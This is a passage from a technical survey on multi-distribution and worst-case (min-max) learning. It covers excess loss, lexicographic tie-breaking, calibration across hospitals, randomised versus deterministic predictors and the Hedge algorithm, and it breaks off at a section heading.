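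The losses of a neural network are not convex in its parameters, but many are convex in its predictions. Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, use this to connect the worst-case problem to the hardest mixture of the distributions, which is the mixture on which the best possible predictor has the highest loss. They show that some minimiser for the hardest mixture solves the worst-case problem if there are finitely many distributions, the learner can choose any bounded function, and the loss is bounded, continuous and convex in the prediction. With squared loss or cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicted probabilities), the minimiser is essentially unique, so any minimiser for the hardest mixture solves the worst-case problem.

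Their method trains one model per population, uses these models to estimate the hardest weighting of the populations, and then either trains a new model on the reweighted data or combines the existing ones. They tested it on income and facial-attribute data, using models built from many small decision trees. When label frequencies differed moderately between groups, test accuracy rose by 2.3% to 5.9% in relative terms. The proof covers a class that contains every bounded function, so it doesn't apply to a narrow class such as the three hypotheses in the table.

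Some problems become convex after a change of variables, a property called hidden convexity. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, assume a one-to-one change of variables that makes every loss strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Each weighted average of the losses then has exactly one minimiser, and every Pareto-optimal solution minimises one of these averages. For example, a reinforcement learning problem with a penalty for departing from a reference policy is not convex in the policy's action probabilities, but it is convex in how often the policy takes each action in each situation.

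If one model can reach the lowest possible loss on every objective at once, minimizing any weighted average of the losses, with every weight positive, gives such a model. Hu and colleagues note that sufficiently wide networks can do this on their training data. That doesn't determine how well they do on new cases, which matters more when training large networks for the worst case.

### Finding the weights

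These results show that suitable weights exist, but in most problems nobody knows them in advance. Jiang and colleagues found that evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced solutions, because in some places a small change in the weights moves the solution a long way along the Pareto front, and in others a large change barely moves it. Trying a few weightings can therefore miss the balanced solution even when a weighting between them would select it.

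Weighted averages nevertheless do well in practice. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments in which they matched or beat specialised methods for training on many tasks. It identifies finding good weights efficiently as the main open problem, since a search usually takes several training runs. Hu and colleagues accept the earlier experiments of this kind and object only to the theory offered to explain them, which assumes convexity that neural networks don't have.

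The choice of weights also determines how much loss is acceptable on each objective. Słowik and Bottou proved a converse to their first theorem: any local minimum of a weighted average is also a local minimum of a worst-case problem in which we subtract a fixed allowance from each loss before taking the largest. Each allowance is the value of that loss at the minimum. With a weight of 0.8 on the first hospital in the table, h1 minimises the weighted average. It also minimises the larger of L_1(h) and L_2(h) − 0.6, so training with those weights amounts to allowing the second hospital a loss of 0.6 and the first none.

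## What the worst-case criterion itself leaves out

The min-max criterion depends only on the largest loss, so it can rank a predictor equal to one that dominates it, as with h3 and h4 earlier. This matters most when one objective is hard. Suppose no hypothesis in H has a loss below 0.40 on objective 1, perhaps because the outcome is partly random. Predictors with losses of (0.40, 0.05) and (0.40, 0.35) then tie for the lowest possible worst-case loss. The lowest loss that H allows on an objective is that objective's *floor*, and most of the criterion's problems arise when objectives have different floors.

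### Breaking ties

One remedy is a *lexicographic min-max* solution, which minimises the highest loss, then the second-highest among the remaining hypotheses, then the third-highest, and so on. This selects (0.40, 0.05). Diana, Gill and colleagues proposed it in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) for predictors that serve several demographic groups. Earlier work had broken ties by overall accuracy, which favours the larger groups.

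A tie between worst-case errors has to be exact, but a learner has only estimates. In an example from Diana and colleagues, h1 has error rates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three groups, and h2 has, say, 0.502, 0 and 0.5. The learner may also choose between them at random. The exact solution is h1, since any use of h2 raises the highest error above 0.5. But if the learner overestimates the lowest possible worst case by 0.001, it can use h2 half the time. The errors then become 0.501, 0.25 and 0.25, so a tiny mistake in the first step changes two groups' error rates by 0.25. Diana and colleagues therefore wrote a definition that allows for approximation at each step. They proved that a solution meeting it on the training sample also meets it on new cases if there is enough data from every group.

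*Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) shows when this instability goes away. If the achievable combinations of losses form a shape with flat sides, as they do when the learner can mix finitely many hypotheses at random, a small enough tolerance always gives nearly the right answer. In the example, the tolerance has to be well below 0.001. If the shape has curved sides, there may be no tolerance small enough.

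Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-distribution Learning*, applied the idea to multi-distribution learning by adding a regularising term to the usual min-max objective. They showed that finding an approximate lexicographic solution can be as easy as finding an approximate min-max one, so breaking ties seems to add little difficulty. But it doesn't help when the losses are close but not tied, because the second-highest loss counts only if the highest is as low as possible.

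### Measuring each loss from its floor

Suppose the lowest achievable losses on two objectives, their floors, are 0.40 and 0.05, and the choice is between predictors with losses of (0.40, 0.30) and (0.43, 0.06). Min-max and its lexicographic version both select the first. But the first predictor's loss on objective 2 is 0.25 above the floor, while the second predictor is within 0.03 of the floor on both objectives. The gap between a loss and its floor is called the *excess loss*, or regret.

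Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed minimising the largest excess loss instead of the largest loss:

min over h in H of [ max over i of ( L_i(h) − L_i* ) ], where L_i* is the floor of objective i.

Subtracting the floors lowers every predictor's weighted average by the same amount when the weights are fixed, so it doesn't change which predictor has the lowest average. It matters for the worst-case criterion because it can change which objective is the worst.

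The hospital example from the last section shows how noise distorts the min-max choice. A single forecast of 2 + a days is used for two hospitals, one where stays last exactly two days and another where they average three, with a variance of 0.2. Min-max gives a = 0.6, while minimizing the larger of the two excess losses, a^2 and (1 − a)^2, gives a = 0.5. The noise at the second hospital pulls the min-max forecast towards it, even though no forecast can reduce that noise. If the variance there is 1 or more, min-max gives a = 1, a forecast of three days, and the first hospital has no influence. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, give this effect of noise as the main reason for preferring excess loss when the distributions differ a lot.

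But excess loss can also choose badly. Agarwal and Zhang give an example that, with their small constant set to 0.01, has three hypotheses with these losses:

| Hypothesis | Losses | Excess losses | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f2 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f3 | 0.51, 0.4 | 0.51, 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Excess loss selects f2, which is 0.01 better than f3 on objective 1 and 0.5 worse on objective 2. Min-max selects f3, which Agarwal and Zhang say is arguably the right choice. The problem with excess loss comes from f1, which nobody would use but which makes the lowest achievable loss on objective 1 zero.

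Subtracting floors can also be unfair. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, study patients who have had different medical tests. They prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has extra test results, its floor is no higher than the other's, provided the model can ignore the extra results. So if a hospital orders fewer tests for some patients, their floor will usually be higher, and excess loss will make their high loss look acceptable. Training can't make up for the missing information, but ordering more tests could, and somebody could see the need from the raw loss. It seems sensible to train on excess loss and still report the raw losses.

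### The price of knowing the floors

The learner doesn't know the floors in advance, so it has to estimate them by finding out how well it could do on each objective alone. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm solves a full training problem at every step. Zhang and colleagues found a method for convex losses that takes less computation. For each of the k distributions, their simplest version trains a separate model on T examples and estimates that model's loss on T fresh ones. It then trains the shared model on T more examples from each distribution, using the estimates as the floors. This takes 3kT examples, a constant factor more than ordinary min-max training, and it requires keeping k extra models. When k is too large for that, they suggest subtracting the loss of a single reference model instead, such as the one with the lowest average loss. The result measures how much worse the predictor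 is than the reference, which may be poor for some groups.

Hanashiro and colleagues prove that competing with each distribution's own unknown best error sometimes requires extra data proportional to k.

Errors in the estimates also change which group gets attention. If a group's floor is 0.40 but the estimate is 0.44, a loss of 0.45 appears to be only 0.01 above the floor when it is actually 0.05 above. Konti and colleagues guard against this by lowering each estimate by a margin, which is wider for groups with fewer patients. They also choose the type of model on one set of patients and score it on another, since scoring on the same patients makes the floor look too low. If all the estimates are wrong by the same amount, the error does no harm because the ranking of the groups doesn't change.

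On medical datasets, Konti and colleagues cut worst-group loss by up to 79% and excess loss by up to 95% compared with earlier methods. Their framework also has a new way to share learned information across groups, so these figures don't measure the effect of the criterion alone.

### Losses in different units

Taking the maximum of several losses makes sense only if a given loss is equally bad on every objective. In the earlier table of three hypotheses, h3 has the lowest worst-case loss, with 0.4 on both objectives. If we multiply the losses on objective 2 by ten, the worst-case losses become 6 for h1, 0.6 for h2 and 4 for h3, so h2 has the lowest even though the hypotheses have not changed.

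This can happen by accident. Suppose the second hospital in the length-of-stay example records stays in hours. Its squared errors are then 24^2 = 576 times as large, and min-max predicts three days for everyone. Using excess loss doesn't solve the problem, because the excess is also 576 times as large, which gives a = 0.96 instead of 0.5.

One answer is to divide by a natural range. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, train one agent on many tasks, such as simulated robot manipulation, each with its own reward. They set a target reward for each task and measure

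(target − achieved reward) / (target − reward of a random policy).

This measure is 0 when the agent reaches the target and 1 when it does no better than chance, and multiplying a task's rewards by ten leaves it unchanged. The target should be the highest achievable reward, which again is unknown, so Corrado and colleagues use the highest reward seen so far. But an agent that is stuck on a task would then appear close to the target. To avoid this, if a task has a clear notion of success, they start from an upper limit on the reward and switch to the observed maximum only once the agent usually succeeds.

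Normalising still involves a value judgement, because it assumes that going from chance to the best possible performance is worth the same on every task. Corrado and colleagues note that when tasks conflict, a user can set lower targets for some of them to express a preference. Fixed weights on the losses serve a similar purpose, and someone has to choose those too.

### Harm to well-served groups

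*Levelling down* means making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Rules that require equal error rates are especially open to this objection. If the lowest achievable errors for two groups are 0.40 and 0.05, equalizing them means raising the second group's error to at least 0.40. Diana and colleagues point out that min-max never requires levelling down. Any predictor with the same error on every group has an error of at least OPT, the lowest achievable worst-group error, while a min-max solution has an error of at most OPT on each group.

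Min-max permits levelling down, however, because it ranks (0.40, 0.05) and (0.40, 0.35) equally. A lexicographic solution rules out that case. The choice between (0.40, 0.30) and (0.43, 0.06) is harder. Min-max picks the first, which lowers the worst-served group's error by 0.03 and raises the other's by 0.24. If each group has 100 patients, that prevents 3 errors and causes 24, or 240 if the better-served group has 1,000 patients.

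The argument for accepting this is that the people with the worst service have the strongest claim to an improvement, however small, and that anyone who judges by the total can always justify neglecting them if they are few. The political philosopher John Rawls defended a similar priority for the worst-off members of society. The min-max guarantee also holds for any mix of patients, which is useful in practice because a group that is small in the training data may not stay small. Konti and colleagues note that the mix changes as clinical practice changes.

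The worst-case criterion gives weight only to the worst-served group. Even the smallest reduction in that group's loss therefore justifies any increase in another group's loss, as long as the other group does not become the worst. Few people would accept a large increase for a reduction of 0.0001. If the worst group's loss is mostly noise, raising other groups' losses achieves very little.

Separate predictors would avoid the conflict, but Diana and colleagues say this may not be possible because groups defined by race, sex and age overlap, and because using group membership to make a prediction may be illegal.

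### Between the worst case and the average

One compromise is to minimise the average of the m highest losses. With m = 1 this is min-max, and with m = k it is the ordinary average. Suppose there are ten hospitals, one of them difficult:

| Predictor | Loss at the difficult hospital | Loss at each of the other nine | Highest loss | Average of worst three | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
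| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.310 |
| B | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.183 | 0.097 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.263 | 0.093 |

Min-max selects A, the average selects C, and the average of the worst three selects B, which looks like the sensible choice.

As described earlier, min-max minimizes the worst weighted average of the losses. If no weight can exceed 1/m, the worst weighted average puts 1/m on each of the m highest losses, which gives their average. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (2022) treats this as one case of a general problem in which the weights must lie in a given convex set. Another case assigns a fixed list of weights, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in order from the highest loss to the lowest. The same algorithm solves all of these.

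A smoother version minimises the sum of exp(c·L_i) over the objectives. A large c makes the highest loss dominate, and a small c brings the result close to an ordinary average. For example, losses of (0.40, 0.30) give a lower sum than (0.43, 0.06) when c = 20, but a higher sum when c = 5. Abernethy and colleagues proved that, without the instability described above, the solution approaches the lexicographic one as c grows. The two highest losses converge quickly, but the others can take arbitrarily long.

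Each of these methods has a setting (m, c or the list of weights) that determines how much harm to some groups is acceptable for a given gain to others, and I know of no purely technical way to choose it.

### What a predicted probability means at each hospital

A predictor is *calibrated* for a population if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that, for example, the outcome occurs in 30% of the cases given a probability of 30%. In *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) found that min-max predictors are not, in general, calibrated for each of their distributions.

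Their analysis covers *proper* losses, such as the squared loss, for which the true probability is always the best forecast. It also assumes that the learner can choose any function. The min-max predictor is then the best predictor for the distribution whose lowest achievable loss is highest, much as Thudi and Maddison found for the hardest mixture. It is calibrated for that distribution, but not necessarily for the others.

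Suppose patients with identical records develop sepsis 5% of the time at one hospital and 30% of the time at another. If the true rate is q, a forecast of p has an expected squared loss of (p − q)^2 + q(1 − q). The lowest possible loss is 0.0475 at the first hospital and 0.21 at the second. The min-max forecast, which minimizes the larger of the two losses, is 30%, with losses of 0.11 and 0.21. That is six times the true rate at the first hospital, and a doctor there who orders an expensive test for anyone with a forecast above 20% would test all of these patients.

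The guarantee permits this because the loss is the sum of the calibration error, here (p − q)^2, and the *refinement error*, the uncertainty that remains once we know the forecast. Min-max limits only that sum. At the 5% hospital the sum may be as high as 0.21, and the refinement error is 0.0475, so the calibration error may be as high as 0.1625. This is an instance of Verma and colleagues' general bound, in which the calibration error on a distribution is at most the highest floor minus that distribution's own floor. The bound is therefore weaker when the floors differ more.

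The min-max forecast may also be wrong at every hospital. If the two hospitals' rates are 20% and 60%, the forecast is 50%, with a loss of 0.25 at both. It is calibrated for the hardest case, which here is a mixture of the two populations, but not for either hospital on its own. Verma and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever the aim is to protect a fixed list of groups.

Using excess loss doesn't fix this miscalibration. If patients with identical records have a 5% risk at one hospital and a 30% risk at another, minimizing the worst-case excess loss gives a forecast of 17.5%, which is wrong by 12.5 points at both. No single forecast can be right for both, so the miscalibration comes from using one predictor, and the criterion only determines how the error is split between the hospitals. If the hospitals differ only in their mix of patient records, the true risk for each record is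 the same everywhere, and a predictor that gives it is both min-max optimal and calibrated at every hospital.

Verma and colleagues suggest adjusting the predicted probabilities separately for each population after training. That takes more data and requires knowing which population a patient belongs to. Their results are entirely theoretical, and the bound is only an upper limit, so they don't show how badly calibrated min-max predictors are in practice.

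## Randomised and deterministic solutions: what each one promises

The min-max criterion applies to two kinds of solution, and its inequality looks almost the same for both. A *deterministic solution* is one fixed function h with

max over i of L_i(h) ≤ OPT + epsilon.

The function may lie outside H, as a majority vote often does. A *randomised solution* is a probability distribution p over hypotheses with

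max over i of E[L_i(h)] ≤ OPT + epsilon, where h is a random draw from p.

To make a prediction with a randomised solution, we draw a hypothesis from p and apply it. Any hypothesis in H that meets the first inequality also gives a randomised solution, with all the probability on that hypothesis. The converse fails because the second inequality limits only the average loss under p on each of the k objectives, and there may be no hypothesis in the mixture that meets the limit on all of them.

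### The largest expected loss and the expected largest loss

In the table of three hypotheses, h1 and h2 each have a loss of 0 on one objective and 0.6 on the other. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected loss of 0.3 on both objectives, which is lower than the OPT of 0.4. But whichever hypothesis is chosen has a worst-case loss of 0.6, the highest in the table.

The randomised guarantee applies to the largest expected loss, max over i of E[L_i(h)], which is 0.3 here. It doesn't apply to the expected largest loss, E[max over i of L_i(h)], which is 0.6. The first quantity never exceeds the second, because L_i(h) is at most the largest loss of h for every h and i, and averaging over the random draw of h preserves this inequality.

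*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studies the same distinction in choosing where to put a shared facility. If two people live two units apart, the midpoint is one unit from each. Tossing a coin to choose between their homes also gives each of them an expected distance of one, but one of them always has to travel two. The coin toss therefore matches the midpoint on the largest expected cost (the *ex-ante* measure) but is twice as bad on the expected largest cost (the *ex-post* measure). If people live along a line and the rule must give nobody a reason to lie about their address, tossing a coin between the leftmost and rightmost addresses is optimal ex ante, but no rule can guarantee an ex-post cost below 1.5 times the optimum.

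For a finite H, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the lowest worst-case loss of any mixture equals the lowest weighted average loss under the hardest weights. Randomising therefore closes the duality gap, which is why the coin's value of 0.3 equals the earlier lower bound on OPT from the hardest weights. The algorithm in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* competes with the best mixture, so its worst expected loss can be well below OPT.

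### Why one loss never needs randomness and several can

When there is only one expected loss to minimise, a mixture's loss is a weighted average of its members' losses. At least one member has a loss no higher than that average, so the learner can use that member alone. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) note in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that the learner therefore never needs to randomise in this case.

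With several losses, by the same argument, for each objective some member has a loss at or below the average, but the member may differ between objectives. In the table, h1's loss is below the coin's average on objective 1 and above it on objective 2, and h2's is the reverse.

A constraint works like an extra objective because it is one more quantity to control. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which a classifier must accept the same proportion of people in two groups. The only deterministic classifiers that comply accept everyone or reject everyone, and each is wrong half the time. A randomised classifier can comply with an error rate of 3/8. These figures arise, for instance, if three quarters of people belong to a group whose records are all identical, with half of them positive, while in the other group half are positive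 and the records show which. A deterministic classifier must treat everyone in the first group alike, so to keep the rates equal it must treat everyone in the second the same way. A randomised one can accept each person in the first group with probability 1/2 and classify everyone in the second correctly.

Randomness can help even with a single performance measure, if that measure is not an expected loss. One example is the geometric mean of the share of sick patients a classifier identifies and the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. If all patients have identical records, a deterministic classifier must give them all the same answer, so one rate is 1, the other is 0, and their geometric mean is 0. Tossing a coin for each patient gives 1/2 for both rates and a geometric mean of 1/2. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that randomised classifiers can systematically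 beat deterministic ones on measures of this kind. The advantage arises when large groups of people have exactly the same risk, because a deterministic cut-off must give everyone in such a group the same answer.

The mixture need not be large. For the problem of minimising one loss subject to m constraints, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) show in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* how to reduce a mixture of many models to at most m + 1.

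### What a single draw guarantees

If a company trains a randomised solution, draws one hypothesis from it and installs only that one, the installed hypothesis can fail completely on one of the objectives. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with k points and k classifiers. Suppose there are k types of patient, hospital i sees only type i, and the right answer is yes for everybody. Classifier h_i outputs no for type i and yes for all other types, so whichever classifier the company installs is wrong for every patient at one hospital.

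Classifier h_i is wrong about every patient at hospital i, so each classifier has a worst-case error of 1. The mixture that picks each of the k classifiers with probability 1/k is wrong 1/k of the time at every hospital, which is 1% with a hundred hospitals. But if one classifier is drawn and used for every patient, each hospital has a 1% chance that the classifier is wrong about all of its patients, and this is certain to happen at some hospital.

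The failure here comes from using one member of the mixture by itself, and other deterministic predictors can avoid it. With three or more classifiers, a majority vote is right about every patient, because only one classifier is wrong on any given type.

If losses are never negative, a single hypothesis drawn from the mixture also has a guarantee. Suppose the mixture's expected loss is at most B on every objective. *Markov's inequality* states that a non-negative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. Taking c = 2k shows that the drawn hypothesis has a loss above 2kB on any given objective with probability at most 1/(2k). By the *union bound*, the probability that this happens on at least one of the k objectives is at most the sum of the k probabilities, which is k × 1/(2k) = 1/2. So with probability at least 1/2, a single draw has a worst-case loss of at most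 2kB. For a randomised solution, B = OPT + epsilon, so this bound is 2k(OPT + epsilon).

With four hospitals and B = 0.05, this limit is 0.40. With ten hospitals it is 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1. The factor of k is unavoidable in general, because in the example of Larsen and colleagues B is 1/k and every draw has a worst-case loss of 1, which equals kB.

More data can offset the factor of 2k only if OPT is zero. The learner can then aim for a tolerance 2k times smaller, which for four hospitals means eight times smaller and roughly eight times as many examples. If OPT is 0.05, more data shrinks epsilon, but the 2k × 0.05 term remains.

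Real mixtures may be much less extreme. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues report that the experiments in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) also included a deterministic classifier, found by searching over a grid of weights. On test data it was generally as good as the randomised one. That search gets harder as the number of constraints grows, and it has no guarantee for a new problem.

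### Drawing once or drawing for every prediction

The randomised guarantee is an average over draws, so its practical meaning depends on how often somebody draws. For the three hypotheses in the table, the long-run losses are:

| What the hospitals use | Loss at hospital 1 | Loss at hospital 2 | Same answer for identical records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 for every patient | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| One coin toss between h1 and h2, kept for good | 0 or 0.6 | 0.6 or 0 | Yes |
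| A new coin toss for every patient | 0.3 | 0.3 | Not always |

If the hospitals toss once and keep the result, they are using a deterministic predictor. Each hospital has an expected loss of 0.3 before the toss, but afterwards one of them has a loss of 0.6 for as long as the model stays in use. The only general bound on that loss is the factor of 2k.

If they toss again for every patient, the guarantee describes what happens in practice. Out of 1,000 patients at either hospital, the model will be wrong on 300, give or take 14. If they toss less often, the average loss varies more, though still less than with a single toss. With a new toss every month, hospital 1's average loss over a year would be 0.3, give or take about 0.09.

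In Lu and colleagues' definition, the prediction for a new patient is a random draw that must be independent of the patient's true outcome, given the patient's features. If a doctor reruns the model until it agrees with her own diagnosis, she breaks this condition, and the expected loss no longer applies to the answers she uses.

### Functions that output probabilities

A fixed function that outputs probabilities is deterministic, as Haghtalab and colleagues point out in a footnote. If a model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 30%, it will give the same estimate for the same record tomorrow. A randomised predictor might output 20% today and 40% tomorrow for that record.

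Randomised and deterministic solutions are easy to confuse because the same function can describe either. A function that assigns 0.3 to a patient may mean that the patient has a 30% chance of sepsis, or that the classifier will answer yes with probability 0.3. If 30% of such patients develop sepsis, a classifier that says yes at random 30% of the time is wrong in 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases, while one that always says no is wrong in 30%.

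A predictor that outputs probabilities often doesn't need randomness. Suppose patients with identical records always develop sepsis at one hospital and never do at another. Tossing a coin between forecasts of 0% and 100% has an expected squared loss of 0.5 at both hospitals, while a fixed forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.25 at both. For any loss that is convex in the prediction, averaging the forecasts is at least as good on every objective as picking one at random. Yes-or-no decisions can't be averaged this way. Any fixed rule, including a majority vote, is always wrong for these patients at one of the two hospitals, while a coin toss is wrong half the time at each.

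### Objections to randomised predictors

Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, list practitioners' complaints that randomised classifiers are harder to debug, test and visualise, and that they complicate the systems that run them. In some uses they make no sense. If a randomised spam filter stops 99% of spam, a spammer can send the same message repeatedly until a copy gets through. With an independent draw for each copy, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% for a hundred copies and 95% for three hundred. A deterministic filter that blocks the first copy blocks all of them, although the spammer can still try small changes to the text.

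Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, also note that randomness at prediction time makes predictions harder to audit and reproduce, and complicates the decisions that rely on them. An investigator who reruns a disputed case may get a different answer from the one the patient got. Logging every draw would allow an exact rerun, but it wouldn't explain to the patient why someone with an identical record got a different result.

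This unequal treatment is the most serious objection, and some researchers dispute it. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta observe that people often accept a lottery as fair if they trust how it works, whatever their own result. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) argues that fairness can even require a lottery. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person with a claim to a scarce good deserves at least a chance of getting it. It also argues that a deterministic model repeats its mistakes, so if many lenders or employers use similar predictions, they turn down the same people every time.

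*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) considers people who change their behaviour to get a favourable decision. A deterministic rule must be either easy to game or so strict that its operator knows it will reject some deserving applicants. Randomising discourages gaming, although some deserving people will still be rejected because the classifiers in the mixture give them different decisions. The operator can publish the whole mixture and its probabilities, so the method doesn't conflict with transparency rules.

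These arguments are strongest when a good is scarce. Sepsis alarms normally aren't, because giving one patient an alarm doesn't prevent another from getting one. Two patients with identical records have the same medical claim to an alarm, and a coin toss that gives it to only one of them distributes errors rather than a scarce good. Tossing a coin between h1 and h2 spreads those errors evenly over two hospitals, which helps the hospitals somewhat but does little for a patient assigned the wrong classifier.

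### Reasons to accept a randomised predictor

The main advantage of randomising is a lower worst-case expected loss, and in some problems the improvement is large. *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (2018) studies the choice of a set of items whose value depends on which of several scenarios occurs. Choosing the set at random can greatly raise the worst expected value across scenarios, and the best distribution over sets can also be easier to find than the best fixed set. Even when each item adds its own value and the only restriction is on the number of items, approximating the best fixed set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in general.

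Randomness also helps when an adversary has corrupted part of the training data. The corrupted sample may fit several possible true distributions, and the learner has to hedge between them, much as it does with several objectives. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) describes a randomised learner whose error rates no deterministic classifier can match. Under one demanding model of corruption, the learner's error is about 1.5 times eta, where eta is the fraction of examples the adversary corrupts. To reach the best rates, the learner has to mix in functions from outside the original class, even for a class of VC dimension 1 and with unlimited data.

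A randomised solution sometimes takes less data to learn. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* shows that, up to logarithms and constants, (d + k)/epsilon^2 examples are enough for a randomised solution, while a learner that must return a single member of H can need d·k/epsilon^2. For d = 100, k = 10 and epsilon = 0.1, these expressions equal 11,000 and 100,000. The second figure reflects two restrictions, that the output must be deterministic and that it must belong to H.

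This advantage doesn't appear in every problem, and some apparent gaps have closed. Balakrishnan and colleagues needed about 1/epsilon^3 examples for a deterministic version of their predictor for many users and about 1/epsilon^2 for a randomised one. Noarov and Roth have since brought the deterministic version down to the randomised rate. But Lu and colleagues later proved that a gap remains for a related goal, where the predictor must be calibrated overall and have no systematic error on any group in a list. If the list is of moderate size, a randomised predictor needs about 1/epsilon^(5/2) examples and a deterministic one about 1/epsilon^(8/3), whatever function it uses. At epsilon = 0.01, ignoring logarithms and constants, the randomised predictor needs 100,000 examples and the deterministic one about 215,000.

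## Solving the problem as a game between a learner and an adversary

An earlier section described an algorithm that raises the weight of whichever hospital has the higher loss and then retrains. It alternated between h1 and h2 and never returned h3. The same procedure finds the best randomised solution if we keep every hypothesis it trains and pick among them at random. To see why, we can treat the problem as a game between a *learner*, which picks hypotheses, and an *adversary*, which picks weights on the k objectives to make the learner's loss high. Both are parts of one training program.

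### The game and its value

In a *zero-sum game*, one player loses exactly what the other gains. The table of three hypotheses becomes such a game if the learner picks a row, the adversary picks a column, and the number where they meet is the learner's loss. Both players may also randomise. The learner then picks a probability distribution p over H, the adversary picks weights w that sum to one, and the expected loss is the usual weighted average:

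L(p, w) = w_1·L_1(p) + ... + w_k·L_k(p).

If the adversary moves second, it can put all the weight on the objective where p does worst, so the learner's loss is the worst-case expected loss of p. If the learner moves second, it can pick the hypothesis with the lowest weighted average of expected losses under w.

Moving second can't hurt a player, who then knows what the other has done. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that it doesn't help either, as long as both players can randomise. This is the *minimax theorem*:

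min over p of [ max over w of L(p, w) ] = max over w of [ min over p of L(p, w) ].

Both sides equal the *value* of the game, V. The left side is the lowest worst-case expected loss of any randomised solution, and the right side is the lowest weighted average under the hardest weights. OPT is the lowest worst-case loss a learner can reach if it moves first and can't randomise. V never exceeds OPT, and in the table V is 0.3 and OPT is 0.4.

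The theorem also lets us check a solution without knowing V. The worst-case expected loss of any p is an upper bound on V, and for any w, the lowest weighted average loss that a predictor can achieve is a lower bound. If the two bounds differ by 0.01, then the worst-case expected loss of p is within 0.01 of the best that any randomised solution can achieve.

A pair (p, w) is an *epsilon-equilibrium* if neither player could gain more than epsilon by changing only its own choice. Awasthi and colleagues note that p is then a 2·epsilon-optimal randomised solution. Its expected loss on any objective is at most L(p, w) + epsilon. That is at most 2·epsilon above the lowest weighted average loss under w, which is at most V. The largest expected loss is therefore at most V + 2·epsilon. An equilibrium doesn't guarantee the same limit on the expected largest loss, although a formula in Haghtalab and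 colleagues' *On-Demand Sampling* gives that limit. In the table, the equilibrium mixture of h1 and h2 has an expected largest loss of 0.6, well above OPT.

If H is small and every loss is known, linear programming finds the best p and w directly. Usually H is too large and the losses are unknown. Freund and Schapire showed in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) that the players can instead approach the solution by playing many rounds and learning from the earlier ones.

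### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

Suppose the players choose p_t and w_t in round t, for T rounds. A player's *regret* is the gap between its total result and the best total that one fixed choice would have given it against the same moves by the other player:

learner's regret = sum over t of L(p_t, w_t) − min over h in H of [ sum over t of L(h, w_t) ],

adversary's regret = max over i of [ sum over t of L_i(p_t) ] − sum over t of L(p_t, w_t).

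A no-regret algorithm makes the regret per round shrink to zero as T grows, whatever the other player does. The standard example is *Hedge*, from Freund and Schapire (1996), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, which adapted an earlier rule of Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. When the adversary uses Hedge, its weight on objective i is proportional to

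exp(eta·S_i),

where S_i is the learner's total loss on objective i so far and eta is a step size. All weights are equal in the first round. Objectives on which the learner has done badly then gain weight, and a larger eta makes them gain it faster. A learner can also use Hedge to choose among hypotheses, with a minus sign in the exponent so that hypotheses with high losses lose weight.

The regret bound for Hedge has a short proof when losses lie between 0 and 1 and eta is at most 1. Let W be the sum of exp(eta·S_i) over the k objectives, which is k at the start. Suppose the weighted average loss in some round is g. Because e^x ≤ 1 + x + x^2 for x between 0 and 1, that round multiplies W by at most 1 + eta·g + eta^2, which is at most exp(eta·g + eta^2). If G is the sum of g over all T rounds, W ends at no more than k·exp(eta·G + eta^2·T). But W is also at least exp(eta·S_i) for every i.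 Taking logarithms and dividing by eta gives

S_i − G ≤ ln k / eta + eta·T for every objective i.

For the objective with the largest total, the left side is the adversary's regret. Choosing eta = √(ln k / T) makes the two terms on the right equal, so the regret is at most 2·√(T ln k).

The regret per round is therefore at most 2·√(ln k / T), which is epsilon or less once

T ≥ 4 ln k / epsilon^2.

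For k = 50 and epsilon = 0.05, this comes to about 6,300 rounds. Doubling k to 100 raises it only to about 7,400, while halving epsilon raises it to about 25,000. A more careful proof gives a bound of √(T ln k / 2), which *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (Guo, Mu and Yang, 2024) quotes from a textbook. With this bound and a larger step size, the 6,300 rounds fall to about 780.

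### Four rounds on the table

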